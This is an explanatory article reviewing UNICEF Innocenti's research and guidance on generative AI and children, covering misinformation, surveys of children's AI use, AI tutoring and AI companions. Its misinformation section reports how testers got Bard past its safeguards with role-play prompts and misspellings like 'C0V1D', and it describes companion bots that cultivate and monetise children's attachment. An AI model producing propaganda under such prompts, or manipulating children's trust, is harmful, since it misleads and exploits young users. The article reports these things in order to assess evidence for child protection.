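# UNICEF Innocenti on the risks and opportunities of generative AI for children

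## The 2023 brief on generative AI and the guidance that followed

UNICEF Innocenti, based in Florence, is the research office of UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. Until 2026 its full name was the Global Office of Research and Foresight; its newer publications appear under the name Office of Strategy and Evidence – Innocenti. In 2023, some months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, the office published a short brief on how generative AI might benefit or harm children. Generative AI is software that learns patterns from a large amount of existing material and then produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code with similar characteristics. UNICEF has since published guidance for governments and companies, surveys of children, and papers on chatbots and on AI-made sexual images.

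UNICEF bases its positions on the Convention on the Rights of the Child, a 1989 treaty that every country but the United States has ratified. States that ratify it take on a legal duty to respect, protect and fulfil the rights of everyone under 18, and must report on their record to the Committee on the Rights of the Child, a panel of independent experts. The Committee has drawn four general principles from the text: states must not discriminate between children, must take a child's own views seriously, must treat a child's best interests as a primary consideration in decisions that concern the child, and must protect every child's life and development. In 2021 the Committee acknowledged AI as part of the digital environment in which these rights apply. The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, still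 identifies a need for more guidance to help states regulate. Many of UNICEF's requests are addressed to companies, which the Convention affects only through the laws that states pass.

UNICEF had written about AI before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 its Office of Global Insight and Policy in New York, which is separate from Innocenti, released a draft of *Policy guidance on AI for children* with money from the Finnish government. UNICEF staff had reviewed 19 national AI strategies and found little in them about children beyond education, health and privacy. The draft set out nine requirements for what it calls child-centred AI, and a second version followed at the end of 2021. The drafters had in mind recommendation algorithms, smart toys, voice assistants, software that helps decide on welfare payments or access to schooling, and simpler chatbots that could not write an essay.

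### What the brief covered

UNICEF's 2023 brief, *Generative AI*, takes about ten minutes to read, and much of it consists of open questions. UNICEF listed four possible benefits: tutoring systems that adapt to a child's pace, tools for making stories, art, music and software, new ways for children with disabilities to work with computers, and earlier detection of health and developmental problems. A tutoring product already existed, a chatbot that the education site Khan Academy had tuned for learning conversations. UNICEF gave no measured results for any of the four benefits, which is understandable because the products were months old. But this leaves the brief lopsided, since it supports several of the risks with incidents and tests.

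The urgency came from how quickly children seemed to be adopting the technology. Snapchat had just introduced an "AI friend" to its 375 million daily users, many of them teenagers. For evidence of use, UNICEF relied on what it called a small online poll in the United States, in which 58 per cent of 12–18-year-olds but only 30 per cent of parents had used ChatGPT. The figures come from *New Poll Finds Parents Lag Behind Kids on AI* (2023), a release by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on media. According to The Hill's *Teens use, hear of ChatGPT more than parents* (2023), the pollsters surveyed 300 students and 1,181 parents, with margins of error of 5.7 and 2.9 percentage points.

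Students in that poll led parents by 28 points, a gap far too wide to be noise. The poll is weaker support for UNICEF's broader suggestion that children around the world use these tools much more than adults do, because it covered one country and compared students with parents rather than with adults in general. Common Sense Media also described the 30 per cent in two ways, as parents who had used ChatGPT and as parents who had used it or heard a lot about it.

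UNICEF grouped the risks under four headings. The first, and by far the longest, covered disinformation and harmful and illegal content, including photo-realistic sexual abuse imagery (discussed in its own section below). It also included bad advice from chatbots. One of UNICEF's examples, Amazon's Alexa suggesting that a child touch a coin to an electrical socket, fits poorly because Alexa retrieved that "challenge" from a web page in 2021 rather than generating it.

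Under the second heading, influence on children's views, UNICEF cited research in which biased writing assistants nudged people towards particular opinions while they wrote essays. It also quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that online competition could "shift from attention to intimacy", with bots winning a child's trust before exploiting it. The third heading, work, covered the jobs today's children may not find, what schools should teach in response, and the poorly paid people who label training data now. The fourth was inequality, since new technology tends to reach richer places first. The evidence weakens down the list. Experiments support the point about essay writing, but the claims about jobs rest only on predictions, and UNICEF based its concern about inequality on how earlier technologies had spread.

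### Misinformation

UNICEF warned that generative AI could worsen misinformation because it produces text instantly and at very low cost. It cited findings that people cannot tell such text from human writing and find it more persuasive. People had also been unable to tell synthetic faces from real ones, and some rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy. UNICEF argued that personalised messages would be harder to moderate, because if every target sees a different message, there is no single item to find and remove. In a one-to-one chat, a bot can also answer each doubt as the person raises it. Propagandists could then run influence operations at a new scale or flood a public consultation with automatic submissions. Eventually, people could come to doubt everything they see online, including UNICEF's own information. UNICEF considered children especially exposed because their cognitive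 capacities are still developing.

The last step can harm children without making them believe a falsehood, because they may stop believing true things. That harm is harder to detect than a child repeating a hoax. In 2023, the early steps had experimental support. The middle steps were forecasts, and UNICEF mostly presented them as such.

The brief cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Misinformation on Bard, Google’s new AI chat*. The Center, a campaign group, drew up 100 false and potentially harmful narratives on nine themes, including vaccines, climate change, antisemitism and the war in Ukraine. Researchers spent up to 15 minutes on each narrative, trying prompts on Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini, and then recorded a prompt and its response. They marked the narrative a fail if Bard had produced false content with no disclaimer, mixed if a disclaimer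 followed, and a pass if it had produced no false content. Bard failed on 78 narratives, had mixed results on 18 and passed on four. It failed on all ten climate narratives but only five of the ten on vaccines.

UNICEF reported the figure of 78 correctly but omitted that Bard usually declined or disagreed when the researchers asked simple questions about the false narratives. This changes the figure's meaning, because the failures came with more elaborate prompts, such as telling Bard to play a character or spelling Covid-19 as "C0V1D".

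The Center measured how easily a determined person could get propaganda out of Bard, and in spring 2023 it was very easy. The result is much weaker evidence of what Bard would tell a 12-year-old who asks whether vaccines are safe. Repeated attempts also raise the score. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard fails on one prompt in ten and a tester tries fifteen independent prompts per narrative. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79 per cent. The Center also did not measure whether anyone would find the text convincing, or whether it would spread further than what propagandists already write by hand.

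Later audits come closer to ordinary use, though their results differ. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots with neutral questions, leading questions that assume the falsehood, and malicious prompts meant to get round safeguards. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard found false information in 35 per cent of responses to news prompts, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Gemini's rate rose from 7 to 17 per cent, though it was still among the better performers. Some of the overall rise is probably because chatbots now answer questions about news and politics, most of which they declined in 2024. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the figure for eleven chatbots at a little over 28 per cent in January 2026.

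In August 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported more favorable results for chatbots. NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR had written 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and were less likely than search engines to repeat falsehoods uncritically. The AI summaries that now appear above search results did worse.

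The question sets differ too much to show a trend, and none of these figures can be compared with Bard's 78. The weakness that the Center exploited remains, however. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) asked voice assistants to read out false claims in the style of a radio report. ChatGPT's voice mode complied 45 per cent of the time and Gemini Live 50 per cent, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time. Chatbots can also give false answers to honest questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a Forum AI study in which researchers found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections.

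The most recent figures on what children encounter, as opposed to what AI systems produce, are British. *Warning that rise of AI is accelerating spread of misinformation amongst children* (2026), from the online safety organisation Internet Matters, reports that 64 per cent of the 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 it surveyed had met false or misleading content within six months. *Helping children navigate misinformation in the age of AI* (2026), by the organisation's head of research, Freeman-Tayler, gives 68 per cent. Scams, fake giveaways and celebrity stories came up more often than false news, and one 14-year-old's example was a claim that eating a lot of kiwis builds muscle. The figure therefore includes false or misleading content that was not made with AI.

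The same organisation found in 2025 that 27 per cent of children had believed a fake or AI-generated news story, and another 41 per cent thought they had. Prothero (2025) reported in *Teens Need More AI Literacy as Fake Content Becomes Harder to Detect* that teenagers in the United States struggle to spot fakes, especially AI-made ones, though most change their behaviour once they realise someone has misled them. Talukder (2026) suggests in *AI-Generated Misinformation and Children* that the young may be easier to fool because they rely on surface cues, have had less practice in critical reading, and are prone to distorted memories. That article is a commentary on existing research and adds no new measurements.

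UNICEF was right that fakes would multiply and become hard to recognise, but it is less clear whether they do the damage it feared. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, assessed 112 AI-made or AI-altered falsehoods that people in the UK had seen tens of millions of times. It judged that 46 had real potential to contribute to harms such as unrest, fraud or damage to health, and that 66 had little or none. These ratings cover a selection of examples and measure potential rather than actual harm. The nearest thing to a trial of the persuasive one-to-one bot is an experiment on Reddit, discussed below under chatbots. Thirty per cent of the British children said that misleading content had made them less trusting of what they see, which could be the loss of trust UNICEF predicted or healthy caution.

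The brief focuses mostly on propagandists aiming AI at children and gives little attention to children going to AI for facts themselves, as they were doing by 2026. Freeman-Tayler reports that 23 per cent use it to check whether something is true, while 59 per cent turn to a trusted adult. Dolejš, in *Mladí lidé začínají spoléhat na zprávy generované umělou inteligencí*, describes a survey of 1,027 Australians aged 10 to 17 in which generative AI had become a common source of news within three years. For these children, how often a chatbot gets ordinary questions wrong probably matters more than how well it resists trick prompts.

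### From general requests to ten requirements

In the brief, UNICEF asked policymakers and companies to support research on how generative AI affects children, and to include children in foresight work (structured thinking about possible futures). It also asked companies to be more transparent and develop AI responsibly, and all governments to back global regulation. The brief set no deadlines and did not specify what companies should disclose or to whom. It referred readers to the nine existing requirements for detail, but acknowledged that generative AI would require fresh interpretation and perhaps new rules.

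In *How can generative AI better serve children's rights?*, Bo Viktor Nylund, writing as Innocenti's director, applies the four general principles of the Convention on the Rights of the Child to generative AI. Under non-discrimination, he discusses unequal internet access, which he calls "digital poverty", and the biases that models learn from training data. He says that respecting children's views means consulting them on design and explaining, in words they understand, what data a tool collects. He treats best interests as a way of weighing decisions, and wants the companies that design the tools to share that responsibility with parents. A four-year study by UNICEF and the LEGO Group persuaded him that game designers can build in well-being from the start. Under the right to life, survival and development, he includes medical research and better teaching, but also AI's demand for energy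 and water and its use by extremist groups.

The four principles are useful for identifying issues but less useful when two of them conflict. For example, a company may have to decide whether protecting younger children with an age limit justifies excluding them from something beneficial.

UNICEF published version 3.0 of its *Guidance on AI and children* in December 2025. The left-hand column below lists the guidance's ten requirements, slightly shortened, and the right-hand column gives the nearest match for each among the nine requirements from 2020.

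| Version 3.0 (2025) | Nearest requirement in the 2020 draft |
|---|---|
| 1. Regulatory frameworks, oversight and compliance | None |
| 2. Safety | 5. Safety |
| 3. Data and privacy | 4. Data and privacy |
| 4. Non-discrimination and fairness | 3. Fairness and non-discrimination |
| 5. Transparency, explainability and accountability | 6. The same |
| 6. Respect for human and child rights through responsible AI practice | 7. Give governments and businesses knowledge of AI and children's rights |
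| 7. Best interests, development and well-being | 1. Development and well-being |
| 8. Inclusion of and for children | 2. The same |
| 9. Prepare and skill children for AI | 8. Prepare children for AI |
| 10. An enabling environment | 9. The same |

Most of the requirements are familiar. The main changes are a new first requirement, on regulation and compliance, and a revised sixth, in which UNICEF once asked governments and firms to know about children's rights and now asks them to respect those rights in practice. Both move the guidance from awareness towards obligation. UNICEF also added material on AI companions, child labour and contaminated datasets in the supply chain, environmental effects, AI-generated abuse images, and AI in armed conflict. The 2023 brief had touched on most of these. Misinformation, the brief's main concern, is not among the additions that UNICEF highlights. UNICEF's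 *Guidance on AI and Children* (2025) mentions AI-generated disinformation as a novel risk in its introduction but has no separate requirement on it.

Under transparency, the earlier guidance quoted by Nylund recommends that developers tell children plainly when they are dealing with an AI system, so that no child mistakes it for a person. The same passage rules out AI as the only input to decisions that shape a child's life, such as a medical diagnosis, a welfare claim or a school application. A human has to make the final decision, and the family should know that AI played a part. Version 3.0 explicitly applies to systems that affect children even if they were not designed for children, which includes every general-purpose chatbot. It also applies to organisations that buy AI from someone else, so a school authority that licenses a tutoring product has responsibilities of its own. UNICEF's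 2020 list of uses did not include procurement.

UNICEF also changed how it drafted the guidance. For the first draft, it held workshops with more than 200 experts from 39 countries and with almost 250 children in Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. For version 3.0, it relied on an expert advisory group, a consultation with civil society, governments and academics, peer review, and new evidence that included a twelve-country study of children and their caregivers. The advisers listed in UNICEF's *AI for children* include a Microsoft policy director, academics and an official of the African Union's development agency. UNICEF's summary of the process describes children as participants in a study but not in workshops, which is a little odd because the document's eighth requirement is to include children.

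### Who has used the guidance, and is it too general?

The guidance is not binding, so its value depends on who uses it. The best evidence of use comes from UNICEF's *Growing up in an AI world* (2021), which names the fashion retailer H&M Group, the Nigerian start-up Imìsí 3D and the Finnish start-up SomeBuddy among eight organisations that tried out the draft. It also reports that the Scottish government formally adopted the guidance as part of its national AI strategy. Scotland is the stronger case because a government endorsed the text, but the account is UNICEF's own and predates ChatGPT. Version 3.0 dates only from December 2025, and so far there are more signs of attention than of use. For example, *UNICEF guidance on AI and children’s rights*, a column in the Ghanaian newspaper Graphic Online, relays the guidance's appeal to governments and companies.

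The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank in Washington, responded to the 2020 draft by urging UNICEF to include strategies, tools and resources for putting the requirements into practice. UNICEF had partly acknowledged this gap in the draft, noting that governments, companies and others had produced more than 160 sets of AI principles, but that far less was known about how to apply them than about what they required. It argued that guidance for every country "must remain high-level" if people are to adapt it to local conditions.

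Companies were still making much the same complaint six years later. In July 2026 UNICEF gathered 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses, in Geneva, under a rule that lets participants report what people said but not who said it. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) summarises the discussion. Participants accepted that children's rights matter but struggled to apply them in their daily work, when product managers are overwhelmed and engineers are thinking about functionality. They asked for checklists, case studies and standards that a team could turn into design choices.

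UNICEF has responded with a growing set of tools. It issued a roadmap for policymakers and a planning sheet for developers to go with the earlier guidance, and version 3.0 has a checklist. In 2025 it added recommendations on what to disclose publicly and a spreadsheet-based kit for child rights impact assessments, in which a company works through how a digital product affects children's rights. These tools are reasonable help for a firm that wants to comply but does not know how.

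The checklist does less to address the other obstacles raised in Geneva. Testing a product for child safety before launch takes time and money, and a company that finds a problem may have created evidence for a lawsuit against itself. Stronger protection for children can also make a shared product worse for the adults who pay for it. A checklist does not change these incentives, though a law might. Some participants thought a recognised safety label could help. They also wanted a worldwide baseline for children's safety and privacy, but acknowledged that countries disagree about what counts as harmful to a child.

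## Children's use of AI and the question of schoolwork

In 2023, UNICEF's main evidence on how many children used generative AI was a poll of 300 American students. UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents*, published in June 2026, provides much better evidence, with figures from household surveys in Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Jordan, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia.

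The questions about AI were part of a survey for Disrupting Harm, a research project on the sexual exploitation of children through technology. UNICEF Innocenti runs the project with INTERPOL and ECPAT International, a network of organisations working against such exploitation. Safe Online, which funds the project, reports in its overview *Disrupting Harm* that the second phase covers twelve countries. The snapshot leaves out Morocco and Tunisia. The project also produced UNICEF's estimate that AI had been used to make fake sexual images of at least 1.2 million children in a year, which is discussed in a separate section below.

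In each country, UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 children aged 12 to 17 who had used the internet in the previous three months, and about 1,000 of their parents or caregivers. The surveys finished in early 2025. *Disrupting Harm in Brazil* (2026), by ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF, reports that interviewers there used a three-stage random sample, skipped unsafe or inaccessible areas that made up 5 per cent of the total, and got a response rate of 53 per cent. This method is far sounder than an online poll, although it excludes children who are offline or under 12.

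### What the survey found

Between 18 and 50 per cent of the children, depending on the country, had used AI at least once. The average was 38 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for parents. Use hardly differed between boys and girls, but it was higher among 15–17-year-olds (44 per cent) than among 12–14-year-olds (33 per cent). Of the children who had used it, 60 per cent had done so for homework, 47 per cent to find information, 30 per cent to make or edit images or videos, 24 per cent for translation and 11 per cent to get advice about things that worried them.

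The 11 per cent who had asked AI for advice are a share of AI users. Only 38 per cent of the surveyed children had used AI, so roughly 4 per cent of all those surveyed had asked it for advice (0.38 × 0.11), and about 23 per cent had used it for homework. UNICEF's press statement, *Children are adopting AI technologies more than three times faster than adults* (2026), gives the advice figure as "more than 2 million children – or 1 in 10", which most readers will take to mean one in ten of all children. The snapshot calls the 11 per cent similar to a Brazilian result, in which 10 per cent of internet-using children had discussed personal problems with generative AI. But the Brazilian figure is a share of all children online, so it should be compared with the 4 per cent.

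The figures for single countries are also less reliable than the averages. Where 18 per cent of 1,000 children had used AI, the results on why they used it come from only about 180 children. A result of 20 per cent would then have a margin of error of about six points either way, and more after accounting for the clustered sample. The highest figure for advice, 21 per cent in one country, is therefore uncertain.

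UNICEF Innocenti asked whether people had ever used AI and gave six examples: ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI, Bing Chat, Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney. All six are generative products, so the survey misses most of the AI that children encounter, such as the algorithms that choose their videos. It may miss some generative AI too, since a child who had only used the assistant inside WhatsApp might not have thought of it. But "ever used" also includes a child who tried ChatGPT once. The snapshot's summary says that millions are "relying on" AI for homework, but the survey did not measure reliance.

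### Are children adopting AI three times faster?

The headline of UNICEF's press statement, which the broadcaster Euronews echoed in *20 million children use AI and adopt it faster than adults* (2026), is wrong as worded. The figures of 38 per cent for children and 12 per cent for parents show use at one moment, and measuring the speed of adoption requires at least two surveys. If 30 per cent of children and 2 per cent of parents had used AI a year earlier, for example, use would have risen by ten percentage points among parents and eight among children, so parents would have adopted it faster. The figures do support the snapshot's own wording, that children are over three times more likely to be users.

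Even that ratio somewhat overstates the gap between children and parents. Every child in the sample used the internet, but the researchers interviewed parents whether or not they used it. If, say, 30 per cent of parents were offline and none of those had used AI, the share among online parents would be about 17 per cent and the ratio would fall from 3.2 to 2.2. The sex of the parents interviewed may also affect the ratio. In Brazil, 84 per cent of them were women, and in four of the ten countries men were more likely than women to have used AI. There is surely still a gap within families, though its size is less certain than the headline figure suggests. The gap matters for UNICEF's argument that many parents cannot help with a tool they have never tried.

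### What children and parents worry about

The survey asked everyone about the same five worries, whether or not they had used AI.

| Worry | Children (%) | Parents or caregivers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI to scam or trick others | 34 | 40 |
| People using AI to spread false information | 32 | 36 |
| People using AI to create fake sexual images or videos | 26 | 31 |
| AI giving me bad advice | 15 | 18 |
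| AI taking away my future job | 14 | 17 |
| None of these | 24 | 17 |
| Did not know or preferred not to answer | 23 | 27 |

Both groups worry more about what other people will do with AI than about what it will do to them directly. The share of children worried about bad advice ranges from 5 to 41 per cent across countries.

UNICEF Innocenti concludes that children are perhaps not concerned enough, and that those without worries need teaching about the risks. This is plausible, but the survey gives it little support, because a child can know that scammers use AI without worrying about it. In most of the countries, children with better digital skills were neither more nor less likely to be concerned, which would be surprising if worry came mainly from knowing more. UNICEF Innocenti takes this to mean that skills training leaves out the risks, but it could equally mean that worry is a poor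 measure of understanding.

### The AI divide

UNICEF Innocenti uses "AI divide" for both the gap between children and parents and the gap between countries. It compares its results on the gap between countries with those of two later studies. EU Kids Online, a European research network, found in its 2026 report that around seven in ten children in Europe had used generative AI, with national figures ranging from 40 to 100 per cent. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reported in February 2026 that 64 per cent of 13–17-year-olds in the United States had used AI chatbots.

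Part of the difference is timing, because the European fieldwork took place about a year after UNICEF's and the technology was spreading quickly. EU Kids Online also counted AI built into platforms that children already use, and Pew's sample had no 12-year-olds. The ranges overlap, since the figure was 50 per cent in UNICEF's highest country and 40 per cent in Europe's lowest, and three of UNICEF's ten countries are themselves in Europe. Timing and wording alone probably do not explain a gap of around 30 points, but it is impossible to tell from these surveys how much would remain if the same researchers asked the same question everywhere at the same time.

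The divide is likely to be wider at the bottom end than the snapshot shows, because the snapshot leaves out children without the internet. In *Skills for an AI world*, an Innocenti article from February, Duncan and Vosloo (2026) report that only one in five people in low-income countries uses the internet and that these countries account for 1 per cent of generative AI traffic. Internet access alone does not close the divide, because language models are trained mostly on material in a few widely spoken languages. A 16-year-old in Kenya also told researchers that they had asked for a picture of an African child and got a picture of a white one.

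Whether the gap harms children who use AI less depends on what the others gain from it. Homework is the most common use, so the question is largely whether AI helps children learn.

### The case for AI tutors

A good human tutor notices where a pupil goes wrong and asks the next useful question, but few families can pay for one. The case for AI tutors is strongest where teachers are scarce. Vosloo (2025), in *How AI can transform Africa's learning crisis into a development opportunity*, another Innocenti article, reports that 89 per cent of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read a simple text.

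UNICEF had no trial results to cite in 2023, but some are now available. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports a randomised trial with 165 students in five British secondary schools. Some students chatted with human tutors, while others had support from LearnLM, a model that Google had tuned for teaching. The LearnLM group solved new problems from later topics 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent for the group with human tutors alone. The safest reading, also given in the paper, is that students with LearnLM did at least as well. The trial was small and exploratory, and the companies that ran it make the products. It also compared AI with human tutoring by chat, which is more help than most children get with their homework.

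*StudentBench* (2026) is a larger study, but its setting is less like ordinary schooling. It gave 2,383 people AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring on questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for postgraduate study in the United States. Learning gains from AI and expert human tutoring were statistically equivalent. One AI tutor matched the humans at about half a cent per percentage point gained, against $4.81 for a human. If anything close to that ratio held for ten-year-olds learning to read, it would matter a great deal for poor school systems. But people preparing for a postgraduate exam can already read and study on their own, unlike the children Vosloo has in mind. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) notes that there is still comparatively little evidence on AI tools tied to a school science curriculum and used under ordinary school conditions.

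The reference to learning styles should be dropped from UNICEF's 2023 promise that tutoring systems could adapt to a child's "learning style and speed", a phrase that also appears in the World Economic Forum's *How will generative AI affect children?* (2023). The theory of learning styles holds that some people learn best from pictures, others from speech and so on, and that teaching works better when it matches their style. To test it, researchers have to sort pupils by style, assign them at random to matched or mismatched lessons, and give everyone the same exam. The theory predicts that each group will do best with its own kind of lesson. A 2008 review by the psychologist Harold Pashler and colleagues found few studies with this design, and several of those contradicted the theory.

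Adapting to a pupil's speed does not depend on the theory. A tutor that slows down or sets another exercise is responding to what the pupil has just got right or wrong. In the mathematics part of *StudentBench*, people who did more correct practice also gained more, which is a more believable explanation of why tutoring works.

In Uruguay, UNICEF is piloting textbooks for children with disabilities in which AI adds narration, describes images and simplifies text. If the descriptions are accurate, they immediately help a blind pupil find out what a diagram contains. However, UNICEF's articles report no measured results from the pilot, and the snapshot does not break down AI use by disability.

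### Cognitive offloading

The opposing fear is cognitive offloading, in which a pupil uses the tool to avoid the thinking that the homework was meant to practise. UNICEF's survey cannot show how common this is, because its category, "to help with homework", covers both a child who asked for an explanation of fractions and one who pasted in the question and copied out the answer. The snapshot compares its 60 per cent with European figures of 35 per cent for summarising or explaining a longer text and 33 per cent for writing essays or stories for school. The lower European figures do not mean that European pupils offload less, because these tasks are more specific and the question covered only the previous month.

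In *Is Artificial Intelligence Exacerbating the Third Digital Divide in Educational Technology?*, a blog post giving his personal views, Vosloo (2025) asks how much learners use AI to help with their homework and how much to do it for them. Innocenti lists an article on the same theme, *AI, cheating and the third digital divide*. The "third divide" comes from the education specialist Michael Trucano. In the first divide, the rich have technology and the poor do not. In the second, the poor have it but lack the skills to use it well. In the third, the rich also have people to help them, while the poor have only the technology. Within a minute, Vosloo had WhatsApp's assistant write a short assignment as the pupil and mark it as the teacher, and it gave itself an A. He doubts that wealth alone protects anyone, since students at top American universities also have AI do their assignments, and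 he suggests that the countries that change their teaching and exams quickest will do best.

Vosloo cites an experiment by Michael Gerlich with 150 participants in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, from secondary school students to working professionals. Some worked without AI, some used it however they liked, and some used it with structured prompting, which made them pause and test their own assumptions. Gerlich also included answers from AI alone as a benchmark. Unguided use encouraged offloading, while structured prompting reduced it and improved critical reasoning. Vosloo infers that unguided AI "may actively deskill students and teachers" in Africa. His "may" is suitably cautious, since a mostly European group's performance on one task does little to show what African pupils will be able to do years later.

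Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe a clearer case of lost skill in a study of doctors looking for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found adenomas in about 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before an AI tool was introduced. They found them in 22.4 per cent in the next three months when they had to work without the tool. Something else may have changed between the two periods, but the drop is large. Cash and colleagues think the worry about losing particular skills is well grounded, but they are much less sure that offloading erodes basic cognitive abilities. Pupils may be worse off than the doctors, who already had the skill before they used AI.

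Some children themselves worry that AI weakens their abilities. In the February article by Duncan and Vosloo, a Mexican teenager says that AI makes schoolwork much faster but "does worsen my research skills". The same article reports that only 8 per cent of surveyed high school students in Mexico regularly check whether AI's answers are accurate. A second article, *Skills for an AI World* (Duncan and Vosloo, 2026), draws on consultations with 97 children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Mozambique, Rwanda and Senegal. Children in four of the five countries worried about laziness and mental decline. These worries are not measurements of harm, and some children may have been repeating what adults had told them, since the Egyptian children were already on an AI training programme and the Rwandan children had debated AI at school.

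The hope and the fear can both be justified because they mostly concern different products. LearnLM was built to teach, and it prompts pupils with questions. UNICEF surveyed children about ChatGPT and Snapchat's chatbot, which usually just give an answer. The good trial results are therefore weak evidence of how AI affects the estimated 13 million children who have used it for homework in the ten countries, and it would be a mistake to reassure their parents with them.

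### Does parental restriction cost children opportunities?

In the survey, children whose parents restricted their online activities were less likely to have used AI. UNICEF Innocenti writes that this "points to the negative outcome of over restriction" and cites earlier UNICEF work in support.

The finding is a correlation, and there are other explanations for it. Parents tend to restrict younger children more, and younger children use AI less anyway; the snapshot does not report any adjustment for age. Restriction may also follow from a bad experience. In Safe Online's *Disrupting Harm in Brazil* (2026), 27 per cent of parents said they would restrict their child's internet use if something online upset the child, so restricted children may be more likely to have had such an experience already. According to the Brazilian report by ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF, survey data of this kind cannot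 establish cause and effect. UNICEF Innocenti makes a similar point elsewhere in the snapshot, noting that digital skills could lead to AI use or result from it.

If restriction really does reduce AI use, it is doing roughly what it is meant to do. Calling that a negative outcome assumes that a child who has never used ChatGPT has lost something, yet the same snapshot warns about offloading and emotional dependency and says that understanding of AI's effects is limited. The survey also did not measure "over" restriction separately from sensible limits. Children whose parents encouraged them to explore online were no more likely to have used AI, which does not fit well with the idea that parental attitudes help or hinder children's use of it. A study that followed the same children for a few years and measured their skills could settle some of this.

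### What UNICEF asks for

UNICEF Innocenti wants governments to invest in digital infrastructure and in "meaningful connectivity" for every child and parent, at home and at school. It asks governments, universities, foundations and companies to pay for research on how AI affects children's development. It also calls for AI literacy teaching for children, parents and teachers, so that pupils use AI to support their learning rather than outsource it. The snapshot gives no costs or deadlines for these proposals.

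The order in which governments act on these requests matters more than the snapshot suggests. Vosloo warns that simply handing out AI tools could backfire, and points to One Laptop per Child, which supplied cheap computers to schools in poor countries and ended in wasted money and poor learning outcomes. In UNICEF's experience, he writes, digital learning depends on teachers as well as software. Connectivity has enough other benefits to be worth paying for without AI. But if it arrives years before trained teachers do, many pupils will first use it to have a chatbot do their homework. Guidelines from China's education ministry are more restrictive than anything in the snapshot and bar primary pupils from using open-ended content generation tools on their own.

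The request for research became more specific in September 2026, when UNICEF co-hosted a meeting on independent AI evaluation during the UN General Assembly in New York with the UN Human Rights Office and Humane Intelligence, an organisation that works on testing AI. A new Independent AI Evaluation Foundation was also launched at the meeting. According to *Putting children at the centre of independent AI evaluation* (UNICEF, 2026), UNICEF's advocacy chief, Lily Caprani, argued that evaluations should not only help prevent the worst harms but also check that children who use AI are "actually learning and flourishing". Henrietta Ridley, UNICEF's AI chief, added that the tests must allow for differences in age, language, culture and circumstances.

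This is probably the most useful of UNICEF's requests on education, because it could distinguish products that teach from products that only produce answers. For homework, an evaluation would have to compare pupils who used a chatbot with similar pupils who did not, and test both groups some weeks later without the chatbot. Good marks on the homework itself would not show that pupils had learned anything, since the chatbot may have done the work.

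## Chatbots and AI companions

In UNICEF Innocenti's survey, 11 per cent of children who used AI had asked it for advice about their worries. Innocenti's writing on conversations like these is mostly about AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend, confidant or partner and to keep up a relationship with the user.

Firmino and Vosloo (2025), in *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*, describe how AI companions differ from ordinary chatbots. The user gives the companion a persona, choosing its hair style and eye colour, for example, and whether it is shy or talkative. The companion stores personal details and uses them in later conversations. It also sends texts, voice notes and "selfies" unprompted, and describes its supposed emotions. Users can buy it virtual flowers, chocolates or cars, so the company can earn money directly from users' attachment.

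General chatbots are acquiring some of the features of companion apps. Olunrewaju, in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*, says that people commonly use dedicated apps, general assistants and chatbots inside messaging services for companionship and emotional support. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, therefore focuses on how a system behaves towards a teenager rather than on what type of product it is. This seems right, since a law that covered only apps sold as companions would not protect a teenager who confides in ChatGPT every night.

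The blurred line also makes usage figures hard to interpret. All Tech Is Human's *AI Companions* cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media in which 72 per cent of American teenagers had used an AI companion and 52 per cent used one regularly. In a survey the organisation published a year earlier, 15 per cent had used generative AI for companionship. Use has probably grown, but much of the difference must come from the wording of the questions.

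### The "three signals"

The Innocenti article *Beyond algorithms* (Vosloo and Aptel, May 2025) identifies three signals of how chatbots may change childhood. Chatbots are reaching children through apps children already use, they become more persuasive when they personalise their messages, and companies are giving them likeable personalities. The three could reinforce one another. A chatbot with information about a child's interests, moods and fears can be better company, so the child tells it more, which lets it personalise its messages further.

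Availability is the best documented of the three. Meta built its assistant into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, and India soon became the assistant's largest market. Google announced that it would offer its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 whose parents agreed. In Britain, the share of 13–18-year-olds using generative AI rose from 37 per cent in 2023 to 77 per cent in 2024, according to the National Literacy Trust.

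However, children in richer countries seem to seek out chatbots more often than they use those built into social apps. In surveys cited by Neugnot-Cerioli, 59 per cent of American teenagers used ChatGPT and 20 per cent used Meta AI. In Britain, 43 per cent used ChatGPT and 31 per cent used Snapchat's My AI. Built-in chatbots may matter more in countries where most children go online through WhatsApp, but the British and American surveys cannot show this.

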